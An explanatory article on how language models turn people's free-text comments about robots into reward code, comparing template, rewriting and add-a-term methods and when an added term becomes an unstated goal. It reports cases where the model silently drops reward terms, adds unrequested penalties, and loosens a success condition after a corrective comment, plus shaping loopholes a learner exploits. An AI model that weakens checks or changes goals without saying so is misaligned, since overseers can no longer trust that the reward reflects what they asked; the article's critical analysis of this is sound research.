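# Turning Free-Text Human Feedback into Robot Rewards Without Adding Unstated Goals

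## What does it mean to turn a comment about a robot into a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error. It tries many actions, usually in a simulator. A formula scores the results, and training shifts the robot towards whatever scored well. People who watch the trained robot respond in ordinary language, such as "not that one" or "can it start further back?" Any free-text remark about a robot's behaviour is a *comment*. Before the robot can train on a comment, a *translator* has to convert it into a change to the formula. The translator is an engineer or, since about 2023, often a large language model that writes the formula as program code.

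Turning a comment into a reward is one small part of the larger problem of getting a machine to act as its user intends. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) attribute part of the difficulty to users understanding only implicitly what they want. Comments let users make some of this explicit, a sentence at a time, after seeing what the robot does.

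### One arm and one ball

*Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.roll_ball* defines a small task in the robot simulator ManiSkill. An arm must push a ball so that it rolls to a target at the other end of a table.

A *policy* is a learned rule that maps the arm's current situation (the positions of the gripper and the ball, and the ball's speed) to its next action. A *rollout* is a record of one run of the policy, which here lasts at most 80 steps. The person who comments normally sees the rollout as a video.

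The *success condition* is a yes-or-no test in the code, which for this task checks whether the ball's centre is within 0.1 metres of the target's centre. In principle, one could train the arm on that test alone. ManiSkill's *Introduction to Task Building* describes a reward of +1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise. But an arm that has not yet learned to touch the ball would score 0 on every attempt, so it would have nothing to learn from.

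So the task also has a fuller *reward function*, which scores every step:

$$
r = \begin{cases} 1 - \tanh(2\,d_{\text{gripper}}) & \text{until the gripper gets behind the ball} \\ 1 + 20\,(1 - \tanh(d_{\text{ball}})) & \text{after that} \\ 30 & \text{whenever the ball is at the target} \end{cases}
$$

Here $d_{\text{gripper}}$ is the gripper's distance from a spot just behind the ball, $d_{\text{ball}}$ is the ball's distance from the target, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Each component of the score is a *reward term*. The term for getting behind the ball is a *shaping term*. The gripper's position doesn't matter in itself, but rewarding the arm for moving there makes the rest of the task easier to learn. The designer does not intend this term to change which behaviour is best.

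A measurable property such as the ball's distance from the target is a *feature*, and the number that sets how much it counts, and in which direction, is its *feature weight*. Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024) write the reward in a form common in this literature, as a weighted sum:

$$R(s_t, a_t) = w^\top \theta(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, $\theta$ lists the features and $w$ lists their weights. The ball task is not quite a plain sum, since it switches from one term to another partway through, but the picture carries over. Closeness to the target has weight 20. Flip the sign of a weight and, other things equal, the arm learns to avoid what it used to seek.

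### "Way too fast"

Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, in *ROSETTA*, built a chain of language models that turns comments into reward code. In one of their examples, the person watches a rollout and says: "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." The code that came out contains these lines:

```python
speed = norm(st[:,7:10])
over = speed > 0.02
rew -= 0.5 * over
```

The first line computes the overall speed from the velocity along each of the three axes. The second checks whether that speed is above 0.02, which is 2 centimetres per second because the simulator works in metres. The third subtracts 0.5 from the reward on every step where the speed is over that limit. In the vocabulary above, the translator added one feature, whether the speed is over the limit, and gave it a weight of −0.5.

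It is a sensible translation, and almost none of its detail is in the comment.

The person didn't say how fast is too fast, and probably could not have given a number, so the translator chose the limit of 0.02. The translator also chose the shape of the penalty. The robot earns nothing extra for going at half the limit, because Srivastava and colleagues prompted the model to handle slowness with a constant upper bound on speed. A different designer might have rewarded the robot more the slower it went, but that would have risked making it stall.

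The comment also leaves open how much the speed matters, and the effect of a 0.5 penalty depends on what else is in the reward. The sample code in the ROSETTA prompts has a distance term with a maximum of 1, so losing 0.5 per step is serious. In the ManiSkill ball task, the same penalty would be negligible, because a single step at the target earns enough to offset sixty steps over the limit.

The "it" in "slow it down" could also mean either the ball or the robot's arm. In the documentation that the ROSETTA models receive, slots 7 to 10 hold the velocity of objects other than the robot, so the code most likely limits the ball's speed and still lets the arm move fast before contact.

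Finally, the comment leaves open whether the old task still holds. Nearly any listener would assume that the robot should do the same job more slowly, but it can't always do both. In the ManiSkill task, the ball starts at least 1.2 metres from the target and the arm has 80 steps, which is four seconds at the simulator's default rate. At 2 centimetres per second, the ball would need almost a minute. A translator who pasted the three lines into that task would be asking for two incompatible things, and given the weights, the arm would very likely keep rolling the ball fast and incur the penalty.

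(The example may be less typical than its place in the paper's opening figure suggests. The instructions to the people who supplied the comments asked for no feedback on speed, citing a technical limitation. Some of them complained about speed anyway.)

### The loop

People seldom stop at one comment. Srivastava and colleagues describe the exchange as a series of rounds, numbered by $t$. At $t = 0$ the robot trains on an ordinary task description $l^{(0)}$, which yields a first policy $\pi^{(0)}$. Each later round runs as follows:

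1. The person watches a rollout of $\pi^{(t-1)}$, the policy that came out of training on the previous reward $R^{(t-1)}$, and gives a comment $h^{(t)}$.
2. The translator takes the latest policy and the whole history $\{l^{(0)}, h^{(1)}, \dots, h^{(t)}\}$ and writes a new reward function $R^{(t)}$.
3. A learning algorithm $A$, running in a simulator $M$, trains a new policy on it: $\pi^{(t)} = A_M(R^{(t)})$.

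The translator's aim is to choose $R^{(t)}$ so that

$$F^{(t)}\big(A_M(R^{(t)})\big)$$

is as large as possible, where $F^{(t)}$ is how satisfied the person is with the behaviour of the new policy. Nobody can write $F^{(t)}$ down. The translator has the words to go on, and learns the person's reaction only after training has finished. That reaction also depends on the training: a reward that matches the comment perfectly, but that the algorithm cannot learn from, leaves the person just as dissatisfied.

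The superscript on $F$ matters because the person's wishes change. In one sequence from the ROSETTA experiments, a robot starts by pushing a ball to a goal. The person first asks it to push the ball as far right as it can, then to push it with a spinning motion, then suggests that it could use its gripper "to just rotate the ball". The translator rendered this third comment as an instruction to rotate the ball directly towards the goal. The person scored the result 50, which is neutral on the scale, and began the fourth comment by saying that the robot should stop trying to push the ball to the goal position. The person gave a score of 100 once the robot turned the ball in place. Keeping the goal in round three was a defensible guess, since nobody had cancelled it, but it was wrong.

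Ordinary reward design is easier in one respect, because the designer has a fixed task description $l$ and a known score $\bar{F}$, and looks for the reward $R$ that maximises $\bar{F}(A_M(R))$. Eureka, a 2024 system in which a language model writes reward code, works on this version of the problem. For a task of moving an object to a goal, $\bar{F}$ might be minus the object's final distance from the goal. A computer can calculate this without a person's help, so it can try many rewards and keep the best. With comments, every evaluation of $F^{(t)}$ requires a training run and some of a person's patience, so Srivastava and colleagues aim to interpret each comment correctly in a single step.

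Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true reward function might not exist where the judgement is subjective and possibly inconsistent, as with matters of taste. Preferences about how a robot moves may be an example when people can recognise what they like but can't describe it.

### Kinds of comment

Srivastava and colleagues sort comments under some two dozen labels. Six of them matter most for what a translator should do:

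| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Asks for better performance on the task as it stands | "no, get it to the center", when the reward already aimed for the centre |
| Preferential | Adds to or changes what the task requires | "Place them in a line from purple to green to grey", after the robot stacked the cubes |
| Goal-related | Affects what counts as success | "put the ball in the corner of the bin" |
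| Behavioural | Affects other parts of the reward | "go slower, that's stressful to watch" |
| Affirming | Praises something the robot should keep | "Great job no longer jittering" |
| Context-dependent | Makes sense only to someone who knows the rollout or the earlier comments | "other one actually", after "red on top" |

The labels can overlap. "Great job again! Now have green in the middle" is affirming, preferential, goal-related and context-dependent. Whether a comment is corrective or preferential can also depend on what one thinks the task originally included. "Way too fast" is behavioural, but it is corrective if a reasonable speed was always part of the task and preferential if speed is a new requirement.

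The distinction matters because a corrective comment does not permit the translator to change the success condition, while a preferential one may require it. According to the project page for *ROSETTA*, 80% of the comments changed the task requirements and 25% were corrective. The figures add up to more than 100%, presumably because a single comment can do both. For example, the researchers gave both labels to a request that the robot also pick up the other items on the floor, as its task looked unfinished. A translator that treats the original goal as fixed would misread most of these comments. The 80% is probably high for everyday use, though, because the instructions invited people to be creative and to ask for changes of order or location. Someone with a real chore for the robot would likely say more about getting it done properly.

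### Why use words at all

Demonstrating a task and ranking several videos are two older ways of telling a robot what you want, and both need much less interpretation than a comment does.

Demonstrations require you to know how to do the task. Leike and colleagues point out that the user must produce something close to the best behaviour, and they assume that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to achieve it. That seems right for a robot arm with seven joints, because most people can see that it pushed the ball badly but few could steer it through a better push.

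Rankings require only judgement, but they carry little information. A choice between two videos conveys at most one bit and leaves open which difference between them mattered. If you prefer a video in which the ball moves slowly and also happens to stop left of the target, the learner cannot tell which of the two you liked without showing you more pairs. The comment "way too fast" identifies the feature and the direction to change it after one viewing. Metz and colleagues call pairwise comparison very limited compared with the range of signals people use to give one another feedback. People use that range when left to themselves. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) lists commands, counterfactuals, encouragement and explicit preferences among the forms their language takes.

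The experimental results are in line with what one would expect from counting bits. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning* (2024) compared learning from rankings with learning from comparative language, meaning remarks about how the behaviour should differ from what the person just saw. In two simulated environments and a study where people worked with a real robot, comparative language gave better results in less time, and most of the users preferred it. In the journal version, Hirota and co-authors attribute the advantage to people being able to say something more informative after watching a single attempt. Urcelay (2026), in *From Words to Rewards*, used language models to turn written feedback into labels for individual moments of behaviour, and also reports significant gains from fewer interactions than the baseline methods needed. However, these researchers were testing their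 own language-based methods, and comparative remarks are more constrained than the comments people make spontaneously.

### The gaps a translator has to fill

To turn a comment like "too fast" into code, the translator has to choose a threshold, a weight and an object to measure. Most such choices only make the person's comment precise, but others give the robot something new to pursue. Suppose the translator reasons that anyone bothered by speed must be afraid of breakage, and adds a term that rewards keeping the ball away from the table's edge. The robot will now take a different path, for a reason the person never gave and may not share. A term like this is an *unstated goal*, meaning that it changes which behaviour is best and nothing in the comment, its context or the existing task supports it.

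Language models write such terms even when the request is simple. In an experiment from *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a model wrote a reward for a walking robot using the right three quantities (forward speed, uprightness and torso height). But it penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, though the task treats neither as a mistake. The code ran and had no obvious fault. A translator can also fill in too little. Srivastava and colleagues found that their system sometimes ignored most of an oddly phrased comment and returned the old reward nearly unchanged. Their prompts forbid the model to speculate about the intent behind a comment, but a model following that rule still had to come up with the number 0.02.

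## How is a comment turned into reward code?

A translator starts with a comment, an existing reward function and some description of the robot. It can then set the parameters of terms that an engineer wrote in advance, write a new reward program, or write one extra term and add it to the existing reward. These three methods differ mainly in how much of the existing reward the translator can change, and therefore in how much it can add or remove without being asked.

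### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the translator little room. Their reward is a weighted sum of penalties:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ measures how far a quantity is from a target $\psi_i$. The function $n_i$ turns that gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and $w_i$ is the weight. To make a robot raise its body, for example, $r$ is the body's height minus the desired height. Engineers fixed the list of quantities beforehand. For a simulated four-legged robot, the list covers the body's position, tilt and speed, and the placement of the feet.

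Two language models then do the translation:

1. The first rewrites the user's words as a description of a movement, by filling in a form. The form has blanks for numbers, multiple-choice items, and optional lines such as how high to lift each foot.
2. The second turns the completed form into calls to prewritten functions, which set the targets $\psi_i$.

A planner finds the highest-scoring motion and keeps replanning as the robot moves, so no policy has to be trained and the user sees the effect of a comment almost at once. After asking the robot to lift its front right paw, the user can say "Lift it even higher", and the models only have to raise a number in the reward code.

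The first step requires interpretation. In one test, the user says that it's early in the morning and the robot should head towards the sun, so the model has to fill in "east". When Yu and colleagues removed this step and had the second model work directly from the user's words, it often rewarded an open drawer but left out a reward for bringing the robot's hand to the handle. Some expansion of the request is therefore useful. The reward for bringing the hand to the handle is a shaping term, like the one for getting behind the ball in the ManiSkill task.

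The prompts try to stop the expansion there. They forbid descriptions that are not on the form, optional lines that are not absolutely needed, and new functions. But they also tell both models to use their best judgement when unsure of a value, and several lines of the form are compulsory. A request to lift a paw therefore also produces targets for the height, tilt and heading of the body. (The form suggests a level body at normal standing height, so this is usually harmless.)

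The models also determine which parts of the reward carry over from one comment to the next. The second model can call a function that resets the reward, and should do so only for a new task. If the robot is holding up a paw and the user says "spin fast", the model has to infer whether the robot should keep the paw up while spinning or just spin. In the test instructions, the user says "in addition", which resolves the ambiguity.

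So the translator can add little besides numbers and a few stock terms, and every comment has to fit an existing term. "Way too fast" is easy to translate for the four-legged robot, whose form includes target speeds. None of the functions for the simulated robot hand concerns speed, so the same comment can't be translated for it.

A fixed term can also distort a request. In *EUREKA*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) built their own version of the template method and asked it to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible. The model set a target speed of 3.6. Because the term penalises any difference from the target, running faster than 3.6 reduced the robot's reward. This worked no better than training on the speed measure alone.

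Yu and colleagues report that their system reliably handled 90% of 17 test tasks, against 50% for a baseline in which the model calls prewritten skills instead of setting rewards. But nearly all of these tasks were fresh instructions. The only evidence on longer exchanges is two demonstrations. In one, it took four instructions to get the four-legged robot to moonwalk.

### Rewriting the code

A plain sum of terms is also a weak training signal for harder tasks, where a good reward often switches from one term to another, as it does in the ball task. In *TEXT2REWARD*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this by removing the if-else statements from six expert-written rewards and keeping only the sums. These rewards still worked reasonably well on three simple tasks, such as lifting a cube, but failed on the three harder ones. This is a good reason to let the translator write whole programs.

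Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues built, does so with no form and no list of terms. The model (GPT-4) receives a task description and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot observes. Then a loop begins:

1. The model writes 16 reward programs.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each program, and a fixed fitness score ranks the policies.
3. Software summarises the best program's training run, including how the value of each reward term changed over time.
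4. The model reads that program and the summary, and writes 16 new programs.

After five rounds, Eureka keeps the best program it has found.

The prompt for step 4 requires the model to rewrite the entire function if the success rate stays near zero, and allows it to rescale, rewrite or discard any term that barely changes during training. That is reasonable as long as the fitness score determines which program is kept, because a program with a harmful extra term will tend to score badly and be rejected. On 29 simulated tasks, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts 83% of the time. A few of the successful rewards correlated negatively with the expert's reward for the same task, so a reward can produce excellent behaviour even if it is very different from what a person would have written.

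Comments remove this safeguard, since nobody can compute how satisfied the person will be. For their human-feedback experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with a written comment and had the model write one program per round instead of 16. The task was again to make the humanoid run as fast as possible. Four comments produced these changes:

| Comment, in short | What the model changed |
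|---|---|
| It looks like a squat jump; make it resemble running | Added rewards for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for having both feet off the ground |
| It looks like a duck walk; the torso is very low | Doubled the reward for an upright torso; added a penalty for a low torso and a reward for height |
| It hops on one foot | Added penalties for uneven use of the legs and for fast rotation; dropped the low-torso penalty and the height reward |
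| The low-torso penalty has gone; add it back | Restored that penalty, but not the height reward |

The first comment asked for running, so the model had to define running. It penalized having both feet off the ground, which was a bad guess because that happens in every running stride. The mistake may not have mattered much, since that line of code doesn't measure what it is labeled as measuring. According to the simulator code that Ma and colleagues reproduce, the two values it checks are forces at two of the robot's joints, and the force-sensor readings come 21 places later in the list.

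The third change is more worrying because nobody had asked the model to drop the two height terms. The restored penalty matches the lost one exactly, so the model probably still had the earlier program in its context when it left the penalty out. The person caught the omission by looking at the reward. Someone watching only the videos would not have noticed until the duck walk came back. The person mentioned only one of the two terms, and the model did not restore the other.

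The model's first program penalised energy use to encourage efficient movement, although the task description asks only for speed. The penalty stayed in all five programs.

Most viewers nevertheless preferred the final behaviour. Ma and colleagues showed 20 students uninvolved in the research two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with comments and one of the humanoid trained on the best ordinary Eureka reward. Fifteen preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran about a quarter slower. Random choices would produce a split at least this lopsided about 4% of the time, so the preference is probably real. But the test covered one robot and one series of comments, which the researchers supplied themselves while trying to sound colloquial. The students also judged which run looked better, and a run can look better even if its reward contains terms nobody requested.

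### Two kinds of correction in Text2Reward

In Xie and colleagues' system, a person watches a video after each training run and comments on it. The model then receives its previous program, a description of what the robot did, the comment, and an instruction to "re-imagine which steps are missed or wrong". That instruction encourages the model to look for problems the comment doesn't mention. The initial prompt for manipulation tasks also leaves room for unstated goals. It lists the usual parts of a reward, including a penalty on the robot's actions and optional constraints that the task may imply.

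In one of their examples, the instruction was to make the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, lie down, with no mention of which way up. After seeing the first result, the user wrote that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up", and the retrained robot did so. This comment is easy to translate into reward code because it supplies exactly the detail the instruction lacked.

The other example is a stacking task. The robot must place cube A on cube B and let go. The first policy stacked the cube but kept hold of it, so the person wrote: "The robot should release cube A after stacking it onto cube B." Letting go was already part of the task and of the success condition, so the comment was corrective. The model changed the success condition anyway:

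```python
# before the comment
success = is_obj_on_target and is_obj_static and not is_grasped
# after the comment
success = is_obj_on_target and is_obj_static
```

The new program makes letting go of the cube a bonus instead of a condition for success. The robot used to earn about 3 points per step for holding the stacked cube and 5 for letting go. It now earns 5 and 10. Letting go is still the best behaviour, and the stronger incentive makes sense as a training signal. But the variable `success` is now true even if the robot never lets go, so any later program that relies on it will use the wrong goal.

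The second comment asked for a "denser reward to complete the task more stably". The researchers wrote all the feedback themselves, and most people don't talk about robots this way. The model responded by adding several new terms. One rewards letting go once the cube is in place and still, but the robot can never receive this reward because the program exits earlier whenever those two conditions hold. Another rewards moving the empty gripper towards cube B while cube A is still somewhere else, which conflicts with the existing reward for reaching cube A.

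The robot still learned the task. When the first program came from a prompt containing a worked example, the success rate rose from zero to almost 100% within two rounds. It rose less when the prompt had no example. Each result is based on three samples. The results suggest that comments can repair a reasonable reward, and that a rising success rate is poor evidence that every new term belongs in the reward.

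### Putting people in the place of the fitness score

Two later systems kept the free rewriting and brought back selection. REvolve (2025) uses human judgements instead of Eureka's fitness score to select which reward programs survive. ICPL (2026) has people rank videos of the behaviour that different programs produce, and the language model uses the ranking to write its next programs. On nine simulated tasks, ICPL needed over 30 times fewer queries than older methods that learn from preferences. One likely reason is that the language model starts with a sensible guess about the task, while the older methods learn the reward from comparisons alone.

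Having people choose among candidate rewards should remove terms that visibly spoil the behaviour. It is less likely to remove a term that has no visible effect in the video, or that matters only in situations the video doesn't include. If every candidate penalises energy use, ranking them can't reveal that the penalty was optional. A ranking also doesn't identify which feature to change, whereas a comment can.

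### Adding a term and leaving the old reward alone

The remaining route predates the others discussed here. Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, used a planner that minimises a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. A correction produces a further cost, and the planner minimises the total:

$$C_{\text{new}} = C_{\text{task}} + C_{\text{base}} + C_{\text{language}}$$

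$C_{\text{task}}$ might be the distance to a goal, and $C_{\text{base}}$ covers things like avoiding collisions and respecting the limits of the joints. To obtain $C_{\text{language}}$, a neural network takes the sentence, a picture of the scene and the robot's position, and produces two maps, one that assigns a cost to each position and one for velocity. It also produces a mask, which is a second map marking where the cost applies. The mask determines how the system treats the sentence:

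- If the mask covers everything, the sentence is a constraint, such as "go slower" or a request to stay away from an object. The system adds the cost permanently.
- If the mask picks out a path, the sentence names a place to go. When the robot already has a task, the system switches the task cost off, waits until the robot is close to the named place, and then switches the task cost back on.

The second rule suits the situation Sharma and colleagues considered, where the planner is stuck and needs a hint about how to get around an obstacle. Their planner failed in 6.4% of cases. One correction fixed 81% of these failures and two fixed 93%, raising the overall success rate from about 94% to 99%. However, the test scenes were simple, each with two objects from a set of four, and most of the training sentences came from templates.

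This translator can't write a new kind of term, but it can still add preferences that the comment didn't state. The network has to give a cost to every position on the map. When it learns from demonstrations, it gets feedback only on positions along the demonstrated path, and Sharma and colleagues note that its costs for all other positions are guesses. A sentence about going left of a bottle could therefore also raise the cost of a distant corner of the table. That extra cost would be visible only on the map, because no line of code would correspond to it.

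Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, apply the same idea to reinforcement learning with language models. They assume that an engineer can define the task reward once and reuse it, while wishes about how to do the task differ from person to person. The language model writes only the part that covers those wishes. The robot in their set-up learns at two levels, one that chooses the next subtask and one that carries it out, so there are two additions:

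$$\text{reward for choosing a subtask} = r_{\text{opt}} + \tilde r_H(o^-, s, o)$$

$$\text{reward for carrying it out} = r_p + \tilde r_L(s, o, a)$$

Here $o$ is the current subtask and $o^-$ the previous one. The term $r_{\text{opt}}$ is the task reward the robot can expect from carrying out subtask $o$, and $r_p$ rewards completing it. The model writes the terms with a tilde. Because $\tilde r_H$ can depend on the previous subtask, it can encode a preference about order, such as "do the green one first, then the red one". A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't do this unless the state records what the robot did before. A preference about manner, such as carrying the red one slowly, goes into $\tilde r_L$.

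Qian and colleagues report that robots and other agents trained this way completed their tasks and followed the stated wishes better than agents trained with a single-level reward. As they define the problem, the single-level reward also leaves the task reward intact and adds to it, so the comparison supports using two levels but doesn't show that adding a term is safer than rewriting the program.

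Leaving the old code intact doesn't guarantee that the robot still does the old task. If the speed penalty in the ball task rises from 0.5 to 500, the arm gets the most reward by leaving the ball where it is, even though every line of the original reward is still there. Qian and colleagues list compatibility with the task reward as one of the two main challenges.

### How the routes compare

| Route | What stays the same | What a person can inspect | What can drift |
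|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template (Yu and colleagues) | The list of available terms | A completed form in plain English and a few function calls | The numbers, and the meaning of comments that fit no term |
| Rewriting the code (Ma and colleagues; Xie and colleagues) | Nothing, unless the model chooses to keep it | The whole program, and its differences from the last one | Any term, including the success condition |
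| Adding a term (Sharma and colleagues; Qian and colleagues) | The old reward, though not necessarily its influence | The new term by itself | The size of the addition, and the pile of earlier additions |

On this comparison, adding a term looks like the best default for someone who worries about unstated goals. A reviewer has one new piece to read and can ask of it whether the comment supports it. With a rewritten program, the reviewer also has to look for what has disappeared, which is harder. (Comparing the two versions line by line would have exposed the missing height terms in the Eureka experiment immediately, so anyone who does let a model rewrite the code should at least do that.)

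Adding a term to the reward fails when the comment is meant to cancel an existing requirement. In the ROSETTA experiments, one person wanted the robot to turn the ball in place instead of reaching the goal, and no modest addition to a reward for reaching the goal would have satisfied them. Sharma and colleagues' algorithm can suspend the task temporarily, but it then reinstates the task, and it has no step for removing a constraint that the person no longer wants. Since most of the ROSETTA comments changed the task requirements, a translator that can only add terms would often keep too much of the original task.

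The engineering of the 2022 and 2023 systems is now mostly of historical interest. Eureka and Text2Reward both used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models should make far fewer coding mistakes such as adding a bonus the robot can never receive. But better coding doesn't determine what the translator is allowed to add. The energy penalty was coded correctly, and a stronger model given the same prompt might well include it again.

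Later work has therefore changed the translator's instructions as well as the model. ROSETTA, which Srivastava and colleagues compared with Eureka and Text2Reward, still lets the model write the whole program but forbids it to speculate about intent. Other methods fix the list of features and let the comment change only their weights.

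## When does interpreting a comment become adding a goal?

Banning speculation requires distinguishing it from understanding a comment. A translator that added nothing couldn't handle "Not that one!", because the comment doesn't say what the person wants. The additions below are ordered from those any listener would make to those the person may never have had in mind.

| Addition | Example | What supports it |
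|---|---|---|
| Resolving a reference | "Not that one!", after the robot moved the blue cube, means the red cube | The scene has only two cubes |
| Carrying over context | "the block can go further", after the robot moved the cube right, means further right | The direction in the last rollout |
| Choosing a number | "Way too fast" becomes a limit of 0.02 | The comment gives the direction of the change, but no amount |
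| Adding a shaping term | The robot earns a little for getting its gripper behind the ball | The robot needs help learning the existing task |
| Assuming a common norm | The robot loses points for knocking over a glass nobody mentioned | Almost everyone would want this |
| Inventing a goal | "Way too fast" becomes a reward for keeping the ball away from the table's edge | A guess about why the person objected |

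The cube examples come from ROSETTA's prompts. In another example there, the robot has put a banana on one of four shelves. The person asks for "another one", and the model answer lists the three remaining shelves without picking one. That seems right, because the person ruled out one shelf and expressed no preference among the others. A translator that chose Shelf 2 would add a small preference the person hadn't expressed.

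Context is a less reliable guide. One person asked the robot, "can it start further back?" and then said, "no, get it to the center". Srivastava and colleagues wanted the translator to keep the earlier request, although the new comment didn't repeat it. Most listeners would do the same. But in the ball-spinning exchange, carrying the old goal forward meant keeping it after the person had lost interest in it.

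A comment usually leaves a range of acceptable numerical values. Choosing one becomes a problem when it rules out something the person cares about more. One person wanted the robot to push the ball along the table to a spot next to the bin, instead of picking it up. The system turned "next to the bin" into one exact point, because a point is usually easier to learn than a region, but this point was hard to reach by pushing. The policies with high success rates picked the ball up and placed it there, but the person chose a policy that pushed the ball feebly and never succeeded.

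Common norms are the hardest case. The translator really does add a goal, and is usually right to think that the person shares it.

### A test for added terms

Let $\Pi^*(R)$ be the set of policies that score best under a reward $R$. Suppose a translator adds a term $F$ and

$$\Pi^*(R + F) = \Pi^*(R).$$

$F$ acts as a goal exactly when the two sets differ, whatever its author had in mind. It then needs support from the comment, its context or the existing task. A speed limit should make the sets differ, because the person asked for different behaviour. A reward for staying away from the table's edge also makes them differ, but nothing in the comment, its context or the existing task supports it.

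Nobody can list the best policies for a real robot, so the test needs a shortcut. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, supplied one for shaping terms. They proved that a designer can add any reward of the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing which policies are best. Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *potential* $\Phi$ can be any function that gives each state a number. In the ball task, it could be the ball's closeness to the target. The robot would then earn reward as the ball approached the target and pay it back if the ball rolled away.

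This works because the payments cancel. Over a run of $T$ steps, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The robot doesn't control its starting state $s_0$, so if the final state has a potential of zero, the shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount and the policies keep the same ranking. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that when runs have a limited length, the potential must be zero in every state where a run can end. Otherwise the robot earns extra reward for being in a high-potential state when time runs out, which is a new goal.

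*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives an example with a bicycle. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so riding back and forth gains 1 point per round trip. With no discounting and no time limit, doing this for long enough earns more than going to the goal. If the 3 points come from a potential instead, they are subtracted again for each step away. A step back then loses 4 points, and a round trip loses 2, as it did before the shaping. Klassen also quotes a 1998 report of the problem occurring in practice. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for cycling towards a goal without penalising it for cycling away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

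### Why most generated shaping terms fail the test

Language models rarely write shaping terms in this form. They usually reward the robot at every step for being in a good position, whereas a potential-based term rewards it only for moving to a better one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that the 1999 theorem therefore doesn't cover Text2Reward or Eureka, and that bad output from the model can change the best policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges the same about its own generated rewards, which leave out the discount factor and can include penalties for stagnating. It adds that per-step bonuses can favour longer runs or delayed finishing.

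In the ManiSkill ball task, whether the shaping term adds a goal can depend on a detail outside the reward, namely whether the run ends when the robot succeeds. By the formula given earlier, a ball that comes to rest 0.2 metres from the centre of the target earns about 17 points per step, and a ball at the target earns 30. If the run continues after success, the robot earns more by getting the ball to the target. If the run ended at success, the robot would collect the 30 points only once, so it would earn more by stopping the ball just short of the target, as long as more than a few steps remained.

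Failing the test doesn't prove that a term does harm. Ng and colleagues showed that any added reward not based on a potential may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. For a particular task, a wider range of changes is safe, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid, most successful robot learning has used simpler shaping terms that lack the guarantee potentials provide. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* reasonably recommends using a potential or explaining why the task needs something else.

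By the theorem, a potential can't change the best policy, but training may never find that policy, so a misleading potential can still leave the robot with a poor one when training time runs out. Because the best policy stays the same, a potential also can't express a request for different behaviour, so a comment like "Way too fast" needs an ordinary reward term.

This suggests that the translator should put what the person asked for into ordinary reward terms, which someone can check against the comment, and put its own guesses about what helps the robot learn into the potential $\Phi$. The guarantee holds even if those guesses are wrong or the translator revises them during training.

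### Three ways to write "slow down"

An unstated goal can also get in through the shape of a term that the comment does support. Suppose a robot has to cover a distance of 1, earns 5 points for arriving, and has no discounting or time limit. The person asks it to slow down. The translator could charge the robot 0.5 points for each step above a speed of 0.02, or 100 times its speed squared at each step, or 6 times its speed at each step. The totals, including the 5 points for arriving, are:

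| Speed per step | Steps needed | Cap at 0.02 | 100 × speed² | 6 × speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | −5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Standing still | never arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three translations look sensible as code, but the squared penalty favors going as slowly as possible, when the person only asked for slower movement. A robot moving at speed $v$ needs $1/v$ steps, so the penalty adds up to $100v^2 \times 1/v = 100v$. The total score is $5 - 100v$, which keeps rising as the robot slows down. With a limit on the number of steps, the robot would score highest by arriving on the last one allowed.

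The penalty of 6 times the speed adds up to 6 at any speed, because it measures distance travelled. The robot therefore has no reason to prefer one speed over another, and since the penalty exceeds the 5 points for arriving, the robot scores best by not moving. Lowering the 6 to 4 would make the robot move, but every speed would then score 1, so the comment would have no effect.

Only the cap matches the comment, because it rules out the old speed and treats all the slower ones equally. The translator still had to choose 0.02, but the person can at least see that number and change it.

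The cap has its own flaw, which the table doesn't show. The penalty is the same for every step over the limit, so a robot that breaks the limit scores higher by going much faster and finishing sooner. Its total is 0 at a speed of 0.1, compared with −5 at 0.05. This matters only if the robot can't arrive while obeying the limit, in which case the penalty encourages it to go faster. Basing the penalty on how far the speed exceeds the limit would remove this incentive.

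### The argument for inferring more

People leave out what they expect the listener to know. Someone who tells a robot to hurry up with the tray does not add that the glasses should stay on it. A translator that requires explicit support for everything will miss some of what the person meant. The ROSETTA experiments show this for references and context. When Srivastava and colleagues removed the step that interprets the comment, the average satisfaction score for context-dependent comments fell from 80 to 68.

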